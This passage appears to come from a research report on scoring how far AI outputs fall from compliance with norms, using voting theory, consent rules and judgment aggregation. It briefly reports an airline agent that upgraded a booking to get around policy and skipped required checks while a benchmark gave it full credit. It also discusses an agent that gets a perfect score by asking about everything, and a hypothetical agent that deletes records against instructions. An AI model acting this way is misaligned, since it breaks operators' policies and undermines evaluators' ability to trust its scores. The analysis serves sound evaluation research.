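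The independence score is closer to a violation score in this report's sense, though the match is only an analogy. One can treat a system's rankings of the full list and of all the shorter lists as a single output, which complies if the rankings all agree. Sana and colleagues hold the full ranking fixed and count the changes needed in the shorter ones, but the nearest compliant output might change the full ranking instead. For example, a system might rank four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* but put *b* ahead of *a* whenever *c* or *d* is missing. The independence score counts two swaps, although a single swap in the full ranking would make all the rankings agree. With three options, the score always equals the number of swaps needed to reach the nearest compliant output.

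### Scottish elections

Sana and colleagues scored five rules on the ballots from 1,070 Scottish local council elections, which use single transferable vote. The rules were plurality, Borda, single transferable vote, and two approval rules that give a point to each of a ballot's top two or top three candidates. Most of the elections had six to nine candidates for three or four seats. Borda scored highest most often on both independence and unanimity. Elections with more candidates tended to have higher independence scores but lower unanimity scores.

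The 2022 result from Renfrewshire Ward 2 shows what information the scores add. The ward had five candidates, so the largest possible total is 30 swaps. The swap counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Rule | Ranking | Independence | Swaps out of 30 | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | McEwan, Paterson, Grady, Hughes, Nelson | 0.93 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Top two | McEwan, Paterson, Grady, Hughes, Nelson | 0.93 | 2 | 1.00 |
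| Top three | McEwan, Hughes, Paterson, Grady, Nelson | 0.90 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | McEwan, Grady, Paterson, Nelson, Hughes | 0.80 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | McEwan, Grady, Paterson, Nelson, Hughes | 0.73 | 8 | 0.44 |

All five rules rank Cathy McEwan first, and she beat every rival head to head. All five also fail independence in this ward. Plurality and single transferable vote give the same ranking, but the ranking under single transferable vote changes more when a candidate withdraws. The result alone does not show this difference.

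Plurality's unanimity score of 0.44 means that for some pair of candidates only about 31% of voters agree with the result. For the top-three rule, the figure is about 43%. Both rules are two swaps from Borda's ranking, which agrees with every majority. The unanimity score therefore separates two rules that the swap distance ties, whereas in the nine-voter example the swap distance separated two rules that the unanimity score tied. The unanimity score depends on the most lopsided majority that a rule overrules, and the swap distance depends on how many majorities it overrules, so an evaluator has to decide which of these matters.

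Sana and colleagues also generated synthetic elections from a version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which each candidate has a hidden strength and stronger candidates tend to rank higher. The settings ranged from candidates of nearly equal strength to one dominant candidate, and each had 100 elections of 1,000 ballots. Borda again did best overall.

However, Borda's lead comes from a comparison of only five rules. Whenever the majorities form a consistent order, as they do in the nine-voter example, a rule that returns this order scores 1 on both measures. The Kemeny rule does this, but it was not among the five. Sana and colleagues describe a method that achieves the best possible unanimity score in every election by ignoring the narrowest majorities, one level at a time, until the rest are consistent. Designing a rule for a high independence score is harder, because the score depends on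 both the rule's first result and its results after each removal.

### What the graded form of Arrow's theorem adds

In the graded version of Arrow's theorem, a rule is a dictatorship if and only if its independence score is 1 and its unanimity score is above 0 in every election. This follows directly from Arrow's theorem, because the scores meet these conditions exactly when the original axioms hold. The result confirms that the scores match the axioms on full compliance. It doesn't show how close to 1 a rule can score without being a dictatorship, which someone choosing between imperfect rules would want to know.

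A useless rule can also get a high independence score. A rule that ignores the votes and lists the candidates alphabetically scores 1 in every election. Sana and colleagues avoid calling the two axioms "fairness" conditions, partly because in politics stability can conflict with responding to changes in opinion, and majority rule can conflict with giving minorities proportional representation.

They also list practical limits. The scores require a complete ranking without ties. Single transferable vote is designed to fill several seats, so turning its result into a ranking is somewhat artificial. Scottish voters often rank only as many candidates as there are seats.

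Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, allow ties in a related measure. They split the voters at random into two groups and prefer the rule whose results for the two groups differ least. They count each pair of candidates tied in either result as half a swap, because otherwise a rule that always declared a complete tie would look perfectly consistent. This is sensible, but it puts a ranking with ties at a positive distance from itself, so the measure is not a distance in the strict sense. They also consider only rules that treat all candidates alike, which excludes the alphabetical rule.

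### Language models that rank

The same removal test works on a language model. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) asked five models to rank the four answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice questions, then removed one answer and asked them to rank the other three. They scored the similarity of the two rankings out of 100. The models' average scores ranged from 65 to 81 when a wrong answer was removed, and from 50 to 66 when the correct answer was removed. GPT-4o had the highest scores in both cases.

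These models are now old, and questions with a right answer are not an ideal test of preference, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Once the correct answer is removed, only wrong answers remain, and there may be no good reason to rank one above another.

Sana and colleagues object to the similarity score's use of edit distance. Edit distance usually counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. In a list of ten, exchanging the third and fourth items takes two edits, and so does exchanging the first and tenth. Swap distance, which counts exchanges of adjacent items, is 1 for the first change and 17 for the second.

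For lists of three, the usual edit distance is even cruder. Every change of order takes exactly two edits, so it is equivalent to the discrete distance. Zhao and colleagues divide by twice the length of the list, which would make 67 the lowest possible score, but they report lower ones. They may have allowed only insertions and deletions, in which case a complete reversal takes four edits and any other change takes two. Random orders would then average 67, which is higher than any of the five models scored with the correct answer removed. The published table has no random baseline, so the drop between the two conditions is easier to trust than the scores.

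More recent experiments measure changes in a model's probabilities as well as in its rankings. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Their independence index is 2/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the factor by which the odds between the original two portfolios rise or fall. The index is 1 if the odds don't change and 0.5 if they triple.

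The average index ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B). A single comparison would score 0.122 if the odds changed about fifteenfold. Yet the models' rankings of the portfolios were fairly stable. When one of two portfolios was plainly better, every model favoured it every time, and most models rarely had circular preferences. According to Buchanan and Foster, the third option mostly changes how strongly a model prefers one portfolio, which affects the choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. A count of reversed choices would therefore miss most of the effect.

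But the size of the effect is hard to compare across models. Buchanan and Foster also estimate how much a given difference in portfolio value moves each model's internal scores, and the estimate for Gemma 4 is nearly forty times the one for Llama 3.1 (8B). If an irrelevant option changed both models' valuations by the same amount, Gemma's odds would move much more. Among the seven models with public weights, the independence index mostly falls as this sensitivity rises, so Llama's good score may come partly from having weak preferences. Buchanan and Foster point to a different cause, a bias towards options in certain positions, which was also strongest in some of the lowest-scoring models. Counting reversed choices avoids the problem of scale, because making a preference stronger or weaker doesn't reverse it.

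### Separating violations from noise

A voting rule always gives the same result for the same votes, but a language model often doesn't. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, had three current models choose one of five options for two users, based on the users' ratings. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. When told whether to maximize the total rating or the less satisfied user's rating, all three models did so perfectly.

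With no rule specified, the models behaved differently. On synthetic ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the option with the highest total in 95.5% of the cases where it made a choice, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 43.9%. Repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20% for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator who removed an option and saw the choice change would need to know how often it changes on an identical prompt before calling the change a violation.

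In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. The tasks included identifying what a bank customer wants. They measured how much adding one option changed the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one. They also ran every list twice and subtracted the variation between identical runs. Without this correction, a noisier model would appear to violate independence more.

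Every kind of extra option still changed the odds, even an unrelated news topic that received almost no probability. The change was typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. On the banking questions, the top choice changed in 5–6% of cases for most kinds of extra option, and in 15% when the extra option was a paraphrase of the wrong answer. These percentages matter to a company that uses only the top choice, while the change in odds matters more to one that acts when a probability passes a threshold.

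Rajput and colleagues made the model almost perfectly independent by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. For a classifier, full compliance with this norm may not be worth the lost accuracy.

Position can also distort a removal test, because removing an option moves those below it up the list. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) reports that the arbitrary order of the input can affect the scores, pairwise preferences and final rankings of models that reorder recommendations. Rajput and colleagues deal with this by averaging over different orders.

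Noise does not explain all the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether each model has one underlying ranking obscured by random errors. A model with such a ranking that usually prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* should prefer *a* to *c* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All the models violated this condition by more than any single ranking with independent random errors could explain.

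### Counting violations when no distance is available

Voting axioms can apply even to a system that writes free text. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system as a function that takes a request and the stated preferences of several stakeholders, and returns an output. For a fixed request, this function is a voting rule (or social choice function), with the stakeholders as voters and the possible outputs as candidates. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses, and education authorities, parents' associations and universities all have views on what it should recommend.

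One axiom they adapt is participation, which requires that stating a preference never leads to an output the stakeholder likes less. To grade a system, they propose counting how often this holds over a set of test cases. Their formula has the inequality reversed, so an evaluator should follow the verbal definition. For unanimity, they suggest comparing the system's output with the one it gives when it ignores all the stakeholders. The system fails if every stakeholder prefers the second output. They present no test results, and they note that any such count would depend heavily on the choice of test cases.

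The count only requires someone to judge which of two outputs a stakeholder prefers, so it works for essays or advice, where there is no agreed measure of distance. But the count would be the same whether a stakeholder gets a slightly worse answer or a terrible one.

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, report both how often violations occur and how large they are. DPO and NLHF are methods for training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. Holliday and colleagues treat each method as a voting rule that takes the original model's probabilities and people's rankings, and returns new probabilities. They applied both to 1,399 sets of rankings from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, each containing rankings of four answers by about 17 people on average.

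With DPO at the usual setting, adding a person who ranked an answer first lowered that answer's probability, or adding one who ranked it last raised it, in about 14–20% of the cases where a single person had a noticeable influence. With NLHF, training on one group's rankings and then another's gave a different result from training in the reverse order in about 18–21% of all cases.

Although these percentages are similar, the violations differ greatly in size. The median change in probability was mostly between 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO. For NLHF, the median distance between the two results was at least 0.35, on a scale where 1 means the two sets of probabilities have nothing in common.

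The two percentages also have different denominators. Depending on the settings, a single person had a noticeable influence in only 13 to 332 of the 1,399 cases. As a share of all cases, DPO's violations would come to no more than about 5%. Holliday and colleagues prefer the narrower denominator because a low violation rate is not reassuring if it is low only because one person rarely matters. Neither the percentage nor the median shows the extreme cases. In one, adding a person who ranked an answer last raised its probability under DPO by about 0.93.

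## Defining full compliance for open-ended outputs

In voting theory, axioms define compliance for a ranking. Open-ended outputs, such as a page of medical advice or an hour of an agent's work, have no ready-made standard, so an evaluator must decide which outputs comply before measuring how far the others fall short. The set of compliant outputs is analogous to a consensus class in voting theory. An evaluator can define this set with a written rule or by having a panel of people accept or reject outputs.

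### A written rule

The coding agent may use only the access its user has approved, so the compliant set contains every sequence of actions in which each file, account and token is on the approved list. A program can check any log against the list, so nobody has to write these sequences out.

Most norms for free text are harder to define precisely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that nobody can fully specify the range of desirable behaviour, because people's judgments rest on tacit knowledge and subtle trade-offs. A written constitution, a list of principles for a model, helps only partly, because someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. A rule such as "give no dangerous medical advice" describes a set of compliant answers but doesn't settle whether a particular answer belongs to it.

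After listing the relevant considerations, the evaluator must also decide how to combine them. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses a moderation system that can remove or keep a post containing "Napalm Girl", a war photograph of a naked child. Removing the post serves a norm about protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Keeping it goes against that norm but preserves both the historical document and access to an image in the public domain. If an option needs two considerations in its favour, the compliant set contains only keeping the post. If one consideration against an option rules it out, the compliant set is empty.

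Stakeholders can also set the terms of a rule. Bachmann and colleagues model them as having minimum requirements for approving a system, such as sufficiently low bias in software that filters job applications. Suppose five stakeholders will tolerate gaps of at most 1, 2, 4, 5 and 10 percentage points between two groups' selection rates. A majority would accept a gap of 4 points, and all five would accept a gap of 1 point. A system with a gap of 6 points is therefore 2 points from compliance if a majority must approve, and 5 points if everyone must. Bachmann and colleagues argue that each use of a system needs its own authorisation, because requirements can vary a lot between uses. The same behaviour could therefore comply in one product and break the norm in another.

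### A panel's judgments

Halpern and colleagues point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they describe it. An evaluator can therefore show outputs to a panel and define compliance as acceptance by enough of its members.

Suppose ten people judge two answers, *x* and *y*, and an answer complies if at least eight people accept it. Six people accept each answer. If distance from compliance is the number of people who would have to change their minds, both answers are at distance 2.

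Ratings can distinguish *x* from *y*. Suppose each person rates the answers from 0 to 10 and accepts anything rated 5 or more. The four objectors to *x* rate it 4, 4, 1 and 0, and the four objectors to *y* rate it 1, 1, 0 and 0. If distance is the smallest total number of points by which ratings must rise, we reach eight acceptances by raising the ratings of the two mildest objectors to 5. The distance is then 1 + 1 = 2 for *x* and 4 + 4 = 8 for *y*. If compliance requires all ten people to accept, the distance is 1 + 1 + 4 + 5 = 11 for *x* and 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 18 for *y*.

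| Acceptances required | *x*, in people | *y*, in people | *x*, in rating points | *y*, in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 of 10 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 18 |

On ratings, *y* is worse than *x* under both requirements. It is four times as far from compliance when eight people must accept, but only about 1.6 times as far when all ten must. A claim that one answer is "four times as bad" therefore depends partly on the choice of threshold.

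Requiring eight acceptances also ignores the two strongest objections to each answer. The person who gave *x* a 0 might be the one the answer endangers, and the score would still be 2. Adding up rating points assumes that a point means the same to everyone, and there is little reason to believe this of ten strangers using a 0–10 scale.

More fundamentally, the distance from a written rule measures how much the output must change, while these distances measure how much the panel must change. They follow voting theory, where the nearest consensus election keeps the candidates and alters the votes. The two kinds of distance can rank AI outputs differently. Deleting one insulting sentence might make *y* acceptable to everyone, while *x* might need a complete rewrite to satisfy two people who mildly dislike its approach. An evaluator who cares about the size of the correction should use the panel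 only to decide which outputs comply, and then measure the distance from the output to the nearest one that the panel accepts.

### When a group should consent

Requiring eight acceptances out of ten is only one way to turn individual judgments into a compliant set. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study the general problem in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* In their model, each person rates a set of options and accepts those above a personal threshold. A rule then selects the options that receive collective consent, and it may select any number of options, including all or none.

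The simplest rule gives consent to every option that a fixed share of people accept. Dong and colleagues prove that four axioms single out this family of rules:

- **Independence:** whether an option receives consent depends only on who accepts that option.
- **Equality:** if every person rates two options the same, both receive consent or neither does.
- **Anonymity:** it does not matter which people hold which views.
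- **Approval monotonicity:** an option with consent keeps it if someone who rejected it lowers her threshold just enough to accept it.

A threshold treats four people with unrelated complaints the same as four people who share a serious one. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt the veto core, an idea that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group can block an option if all its members reject it and agree that enough other options are better. "Enough" means that the group's share of the population plus the share of all options that every member prefers to that option is above 1.

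Suppose *x* and *y* are two of four possible answers, and all four objectors to *y* rank it last. They make up 0.4 of the panel and prefer the other three options, or 0.75 of the total, so their sum of 1.15 exceeds 1 and they can block *y*. Suppose also that the two people who rated *x* 1 and 0 rank it last, while the two who gave it a 4 rank it third. The pair who rank it last reach only 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.95, and no other group of objectors does better, so *x* survives. The veto core therefore keeps *x* and excludes *y*, even though each has four objectors.

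Its weakness is that a large but divided majority may be unable to block any option. Dong and colleagues therefore propose an approval-weighted version, which divides the size of the group by the number of people who accept the option. The pair who rank *x* last then count for 2/6 instead of 2/10, which raises their total to about 1.08 and lets them block *x*. Under this version, an option that fewer than half the people accept never receives consent.

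A third reason to withhold consent from an option is that a clearly better one is available. If everyone accepts some options, the others arguably should not receive consent. Dong and colleagues enforce this with a version of the Smith set, which is based on head-to-head comparisons. A person counts as favouring one option over another if she accepts only the first, or if she rejects both but prefers the first. An option belongs to the set if it beats or ties every other option, either directly or through a chain of wins or ties. Applying this test to the options that survive the approval-weighted veto core satisfies all three principles.

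They tried the rules on five datasets:

- 319 sets of four AI answers to ethical prompts, from OpenAI's CoVal data
- 600 synthetic elections
- 9 political elections
- 60 elections about which patients should receive kidneys, built from a survey of 301 people
- 60 elections about the moral choices of self-driving cars, with 137 countries as voters

The table totals their counts of elections in which each rule allowed an option that one of the principles excludes. The last column covers only the 235 elections in which everyone accepted at least one option.

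| Rule | Fewer than half accept the option (of 1,048) | A minority could block it under the veto core (of 1,048) | Not everyone accepts it, though a unanimous option exists (of 235) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 | 202 | 210 |
| Veto core | 528 | 0 | 214 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 0 | 0 | 192 |
| Smith set | 114 | 24 | 0 |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then Smith set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
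| Smallest total shortfall | 104 | 18 | 0 |

Most of the zeros follow from the definitions, so the failures are more informative. The CoVal answers are closest to a safety evaluation. In 50 of the 319 CoVal cases, the majority threshold allowed an answer that a minority could block, and in 52 the veto core allowed an answer that fewer than half the people accepted. The veto core did much worse elsewhere. In the median political election, only 4% of voters accepted the least popular option it allowed.

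The totals depend heavily on the synthetic elections, and the kidney and driving datasets use ratings the researchers calculated from estimates of what people value. In the CoVal data, annotators could flag an answer as unacceptable, and Dong and colleagues counted every unflagged answer as accepted, so an answer would look more popular than it was if people didn't bother to flag it.

### Adding degrees to consent

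The consent rules return a set, so they don't show whether a rejected answer narrowly missed consent or had no chance. A distance to the set would add this information. One similar measure from Dong and colleagues' experiments is the excess budget, which is the highest total that any group of objectors reaches in the veto test, minus 1. It is 0.15 for *y* and −0.05 for *x*. Replacing negative values with 0 would make it behave like a violation score, with 0 for every answer in the veto core and a positive value for every answer outside it.

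A second measure is how far everyone's veto power could be scaled up before some group could block an option. It is 1.25 times the standard power for *x* and 0.625 times for *y*. On the CoVal data, the two measures rank the answers in almost the same order, with an average rank correlation of −0.97 (negative because a high value means safety on one measure and danger on the other).

Whether a distance preserves the axioms depends on what it counts. A distance that counts the extra people who must accept an answer satisfies a graded form of independence, because it depends only on who accepts the answer now. A distance in rating points violates it, because *x* and *y* have scores of 2 and 8 even though the same six people accept both. Independence in Dong and colleagues' sense excludes the influence of both other options and strength of feeling, and the ratings add the latter.

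Adding up shortfalls can place a less popular answer closer to compliance than a more popular one. Suppose seven people accept one answer and the other three rate it 0, while only four accept another answer and the other six rate it 4. If compliance needs eight acceptances, the more popular answer is 5 points away and the less popular one is 4 points away. The last row of the table on consent shows a similar effect in data. The rule in that row picks the option with the smallest total shortfall below people's thresholds, the same calculation that gave 11 and 18 under unanimity. In 104 elections, it picked an option that fewer than half the people accepted.

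Ratings can also depend on which other options are included. For the CoVal data, Dong and colleagues derived ratings from rankings. If someone accepts only their top answer, the answer ranked just below it is one place short of acceptance. Adding another rejected answer between the two makes the gap two places, even though the person's opinion of the original answer has not changed. Asking people for ratings on a fixed scale avoids this problem, provided they do not rate answers by comparing them with each other.

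When a norm excludes acceptable answers because a clearly better one exists, the smallest change that makes an answer comply may be a change in how people judge a different answer. Suppose a norm requires six acceptances from a panel of ten, but excludes every answer short of unanimity when a unanimous one exists. Six people accept *x*, and all ten accept a third answer, *z*, so *x* does not comply. Making *x* unanimous would take four changed judgments, but if one person rejected *z*, there would be no unanimous answer and *x* would comply. An evaluator can prevent this by holding the judgments of all other outputs fixed, but the distance is then no longer measured to the nearest compliant panel overall.

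Under a version of the veto core with doubled veto power, adding objectors to the panel can help an option, because an existing group of objectors then makes up a smaller share of the panel. In 31 of the 319 CoVal elections and 56 of the 60 kidney elections, some option that had consent would have lost it if some of the people who rejected the option had not taken part. The approval-weighted version avoids this because it divides by the number of people who accept the option.

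### When no output complies

Norms can conflict so that no possible output satisfies all of them. The compliant set is then empty, so there is no compliant output to measure distance from. Treating every distance as infinite would give the best and worst outputs the same score.

Belief merging, a branch of computer science, offers a way around this by combining sources that contradict one another into one consistent result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes the standard distance-based method. The method starts with the results that satisfy certain hard constraints and measures how far each one is from each source, usually as the number of yes-or-no facts that would have to change. It then selects the result with the lowest total distance, or the one whose largest distance is smallest.

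In the encyclopedia's example, two friends want to buy someone a book and take her out to dinner, and a third wants to do neither. Doing both is at distances 0, 0 and 2 from the three friends' wishes, while doing only one is at a distance of 1 from each. Doing both therefore has the smaller total distance (2 against 3), but doing only one has the smaller maximum distance (1 against 2).

According to the encyclopedia, the same methods can merge norms. For an AI system, the hard constraints would describe which outputs are possible, and each norm would take the place of a friend. Each satisfiable norm has its own set of compliant outputs, so the distance to each set is defined even when no output satisfies every norm. However, the method does not require a distance in the strict sense. A detour may be shorter than the direct route, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes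 to Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*.

A panel that decides several linked questions by majority vote can contradict itself. In the standard example from judgment aggregation, the theory of combining yes-or-no judgments, a court must decide whether a contract forbade an act and whether the defendant did it. She is liable if and only if both are true. One judge accepts both claims and finds her liable. Another accepts only that the contract forbade the act, and the third accepts only that she did it, so both find her not liable. By two to one, the court finds that the contract forbade the act, that she did it, and that she is not liable. A panel of three graders could contradict itself in the same way when deciding whether an agent lacked approval, whether it used the access, and whether it therefore broke the norm.

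One remedy is to pick the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the judges. As *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) explains, this agrees with the majority whenever the majority's answers are consistent. In the court's case, it produces a three-way tie between the judges' own sets of answers. Each set differs from each of the other two in two places, for a total of 4, while answering no to everything scores 5. The tied sets disagree on whether the defendant is liable.

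Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, describe another remedy, which they treat as the counterpart of distance rationalization with the Condorcet class. It changes as few individual answers as possible to make the majority's answers consistent, while keeping every judge consistent. If the judge who accepts only the point about the contract drops it, the majority finds only that the defendant did the act, so she is not liable. The verdict is the same if the judge who accepts only that she did the act drops that answer instead. Either repair takes one change, while a verdict of liable would take two. This method therefore settles the verdict, whereas choosing the consistent set of answers nearest to the majority's does not.

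Lang and colleagues prove that both remedies can overturn a unanimous judgment. So can the rule that picks the answer whose largest distance to any judge is smallest. Their example for this last rule can be adapted to an agent. Two reviewers agree that a four-step database migration must be completed in full or left alone, but one wants all four steps and the other wants none. Their shared all-or-nothing judgment counts as a fifth issue. Doing all four steps differs from the second reviewer's judgments on four issues, and doing none differs from the first reviewer's on four. Doing two steps differs from each reviewer's judgments on only three, so the rule selects the half-finished migration that both reviewers ruled out. Lang and colleagues also describe a rule that always keeps unanimous judgments. It settles the issues in order of support and skips any answer that would cause a contradiction.

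### Measuring the conflict itself

An evaluator may also want to know how much of the trouble comes from the norms themselves. *Deontic Reasoning Based On Inconsistency Measures* (Arieli, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) adapts six measures of logical inconsistency to bodies of norms. Two invented examples have the same logical form as two in the paper. In the first, a support agent has three instructions about a customer: do not contact her, contact her and apologise, and contact her and offer a refund. In the second, a maintenance agent has instructions to run a backup tonight, to run an update tonight, and not to run both.

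| Measure | Support agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is any conflict (1 if so) | 1 | 1 |
| Number of minimal conflicts, meaning sets of norms that clash but would not if any one were removed | 2 | 1 |
| Number of norms in at least one minimal conflict | 3 | 3 |
| Minimal conflicts, each weighted by 1 divided by its size | 1 | 1/3 |
| Number of largest possible compatible sets of norms, minus 1 (plus any norms that are impossible on their own) | 1 | 2 |
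| Fewest norms to drop to end the conflict | 1 | 1 |

The measures rank the two agents differently by how much their instructions conflict. Arieli and colleagues favour counting the fewest norms that must be dropped to remove the conflict, because this measure satisfies most of the principles they test. For example, adding a constraint never lowers the measured conflict.

This measure can also compare actions. Requiring the support agent to contact the customer means dropping one norm, and forbidding contact means dropping two. Arieli and colleagues would therefore recommend contact. The usual method, which recommends only what follows from every largest compatible set of norms, recommends neither action. Counting the norms in minimal conflicts does worse, at least for someone who recommends any action that reduces the count. The count falls from 3 to 1 if the agent must contact the customer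 and from 3 to 2 if it must not, so that person would recommend both actions.

Counting norms has a weakness for safety work because it gives a rule against wasting the customer's time the same weight as a rule against endangering her. The count also depends on how the instructions are worded. If a single instruction said to contact the customer, apologise and offer a refund, each action would break one norm, and the count would no longer give a reason to recommend contacting her.

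### The best available output and the unreachable ideal

After computing each output's combined distance from the norms, *D*, the evaluator has to choose a zero point. An output's score is *D* relative to the ideal and *D* − *D*min relative to the best available output, where *D*min is the lowest *D* of any possible output. If *D* is the number of broken norms, contacting the customer scores 1 against the ideal and 0 against the best available output, while leaving her alone scores 2 and 1 respectively.

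Subtracting *D*min lowers every system's score on a given test by the same amount, so it does not change the differences between the average scores of systems that took the same tests. It does matter when systems took different tests. A system that scores 3 where 3 is the minimum has done as well as possible, while one that scores 2 where full compliance was possible has made an avoidable mistake, yet the first looks worse when both are measured against the ideal. The choice also affects pass/fail verdicts, because no system can pass a test with conflicting norms if passing means a distance of 0 from the ideal.

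The score relative to the best available output is fairer to the system but harder to calculate, because the evaluator has to find that output. If the evaluator misses it, the score will be too low, and a system that beats the evaluator's best example will get a negative score. With a panel, the evaluator has to find an answer that more people accept. If no possible answer to a divisive question is acceptable to more than six of the ten people, the distance of 2 for *x* is due to disagreement on the panel, not a fault in the answer.

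The actions available to an agent also change over time. Arieli and colleagues discuss a classic puzzle in which someone who has broken a promise ought to apologise, although the original norm was to keep the promise. Suppose an agent deletes a client's records against instructions and cannot restore them. Nothing it does afterwards can make the whole sequence comply, and the best remaining action is to stop and report the deletion. An agent that reports at once gets 0 if it is scored from that point on against the best available action. This score is useful for judging how the agent handles mistakes, but it leaves out the deletion. Scoring the sequence from the beginning counts the deletion, because the agent could still have left the records alone at that stage.

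An evaluator must also decide whether asking for help is one of the available outputs. When no option is permissible, Baum and Slavkovik suggest that a system might choose the least objectionable one, ask a human or put off acting. If asking always counts as full compliance, *D*min is 0 whenever the agent can reach someone, and the measurements no longer show the conflict. The agent also has no reason to do the work, since it would get a perfect score by asking about everything. A norm against needless questions would give it a reason, but *D* would then have to include that norm's distance along with the others.

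## Measuring how far one output is from compliance

Once an evaluator has decided which outputs comply with a norm, an output's violation score depends on how they measure its distance from those compliant outputs. The table lists six measures for a single norm.

| Measure | Violation score | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete distance | 0 if the output complies, 1 if it does not | A test for compliance |
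| Failed rubric items | Total weight of the failed items, often divided by the weight of all items | A list of items to check and a weight for each |
| Excess over a limit | max(0, value − limit) | A measured quantity and a limit |
| Temporal-logic margin | max(0, −margin) | Measurements over time and a rule in a formal language |
| Edit cost | Lowest total price of changes that make the output comply | A log of actions, a rule that a program can check, and a price for each kind of change |
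| Embedding distance | Smallest value of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the output's vector and that of a compliant example | A model that turns text into vectors, and examples of compliant text |

### Checks and checklists

The discrete distance works for any norm, but it gives every violation the same score. The result also depends on which part of the agent's behaviour the evaluator checks. τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, compares the final state of a database with the expected one. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which a user asked an airline's agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a workaround the airline's policy does not permit. It then cancelled both without the required checks. The benchmark gave full credit because the cancellations were the expected result. The discrete distance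 for this run is therefore 0 if the compliant set consists of database states, and 1 if it consists of sequences of actions.

A checklist gives a finer score. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write the procedure for a task as a list of rules, each with a weight, and score an agent's log by this formula:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

An agent that breaks rules with weights 2 and 3, out of a total of 20, scores 0.75. The formula does not determine the weights. Elkoussy and Perez warn against making them all equal, because a single arithmetic mistake early in a task can then cause every later check that uses the result to fail. They sort the rules into six groups and give little weight to the group that checks exact values.

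The test covered seven models on twelve procedures, with artificial arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but had an average compliance of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B was right 43% of the time but had an average compliance of 0.874. Compliance scores therefore provide information that the share of correct answers does not.

A checklist can count one mistake several times. Agents that broke the rules on the overall order of steps usually also broke the rules on the order of particular pairs, and the pair rules accounted for 55–77% of the weight that models lost. The number of failed items is also a poor guide to how much an output must change. Suppose a checklist requires that the agent requested approval, that the approval came before the deletion, and that the user knew about the deletion in advance. An agent that forgot to ask fails all three, though one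 extra step would fix them. Another agent might fail only the item "the plan suits the user's data" and need a completely new plan.

Some items are also too easy to pass. In a separate experiment with questions about software, Elkoussy and Perez required every file path, number and identifier in an answer to appear in a tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. When they told models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more outputs passed, but most of the additional passes were refusals.

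### Excess over a numerical limit

If a norm sets a limit on something measurable, the evaluator has to choose whether to measure the distance to compliance as a difference or a ratio. A car at 90 km/h in a 60 zone is 30 over the limit, and a car at 50 in a 30 zone is 20 over, so the first car is worse by difference. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues, 2022) instead scores a driver as the limit divided by the speed, up to a maximum of 1. The first car then scores 0.67 and the second 0.60, so the second is worse.

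Bogdoll and colleagues applied this score to traffic recordings from six American cities, which the self-driving company Waymo had published. They also scored following distance by dividing the actual gap by the distance the car would cover in three seconds. If the rule requires 9 metres, a gap of 8.5 metres scores 0.94. The average score was 0.967 for speed and 0.867 for following distance, and severe violations of either rule were rare.

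Ratios are easy to misread. Almost all the speed scores were above 0.75, which means driving less than 33% above the limit (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33), although Bogdoll and colleagues interpret it as no more than 25%. Some of the lowest scores for following distance came from errors in the data, such as two detected vehicles that overlap. An evaluator looking for the worst violations should therefore check that the lowest-scoring cases really happened.

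Time limits work the same way. Chen, Rinderle-Ma and Wen (2025), in *Beyond Yes or No*, try to predict the size of a violation while a business process is still running. One of their rules requires a company to ship goods within 24 hours of confirming an order. If shipping takes 53 hours, the magnitude of the violation is 53 − 24 = 29 hours. A pass/fail prediction would treat an order heading for 25 hours the same as one heading for 100, although a manager could probably still get the first shipped on time.

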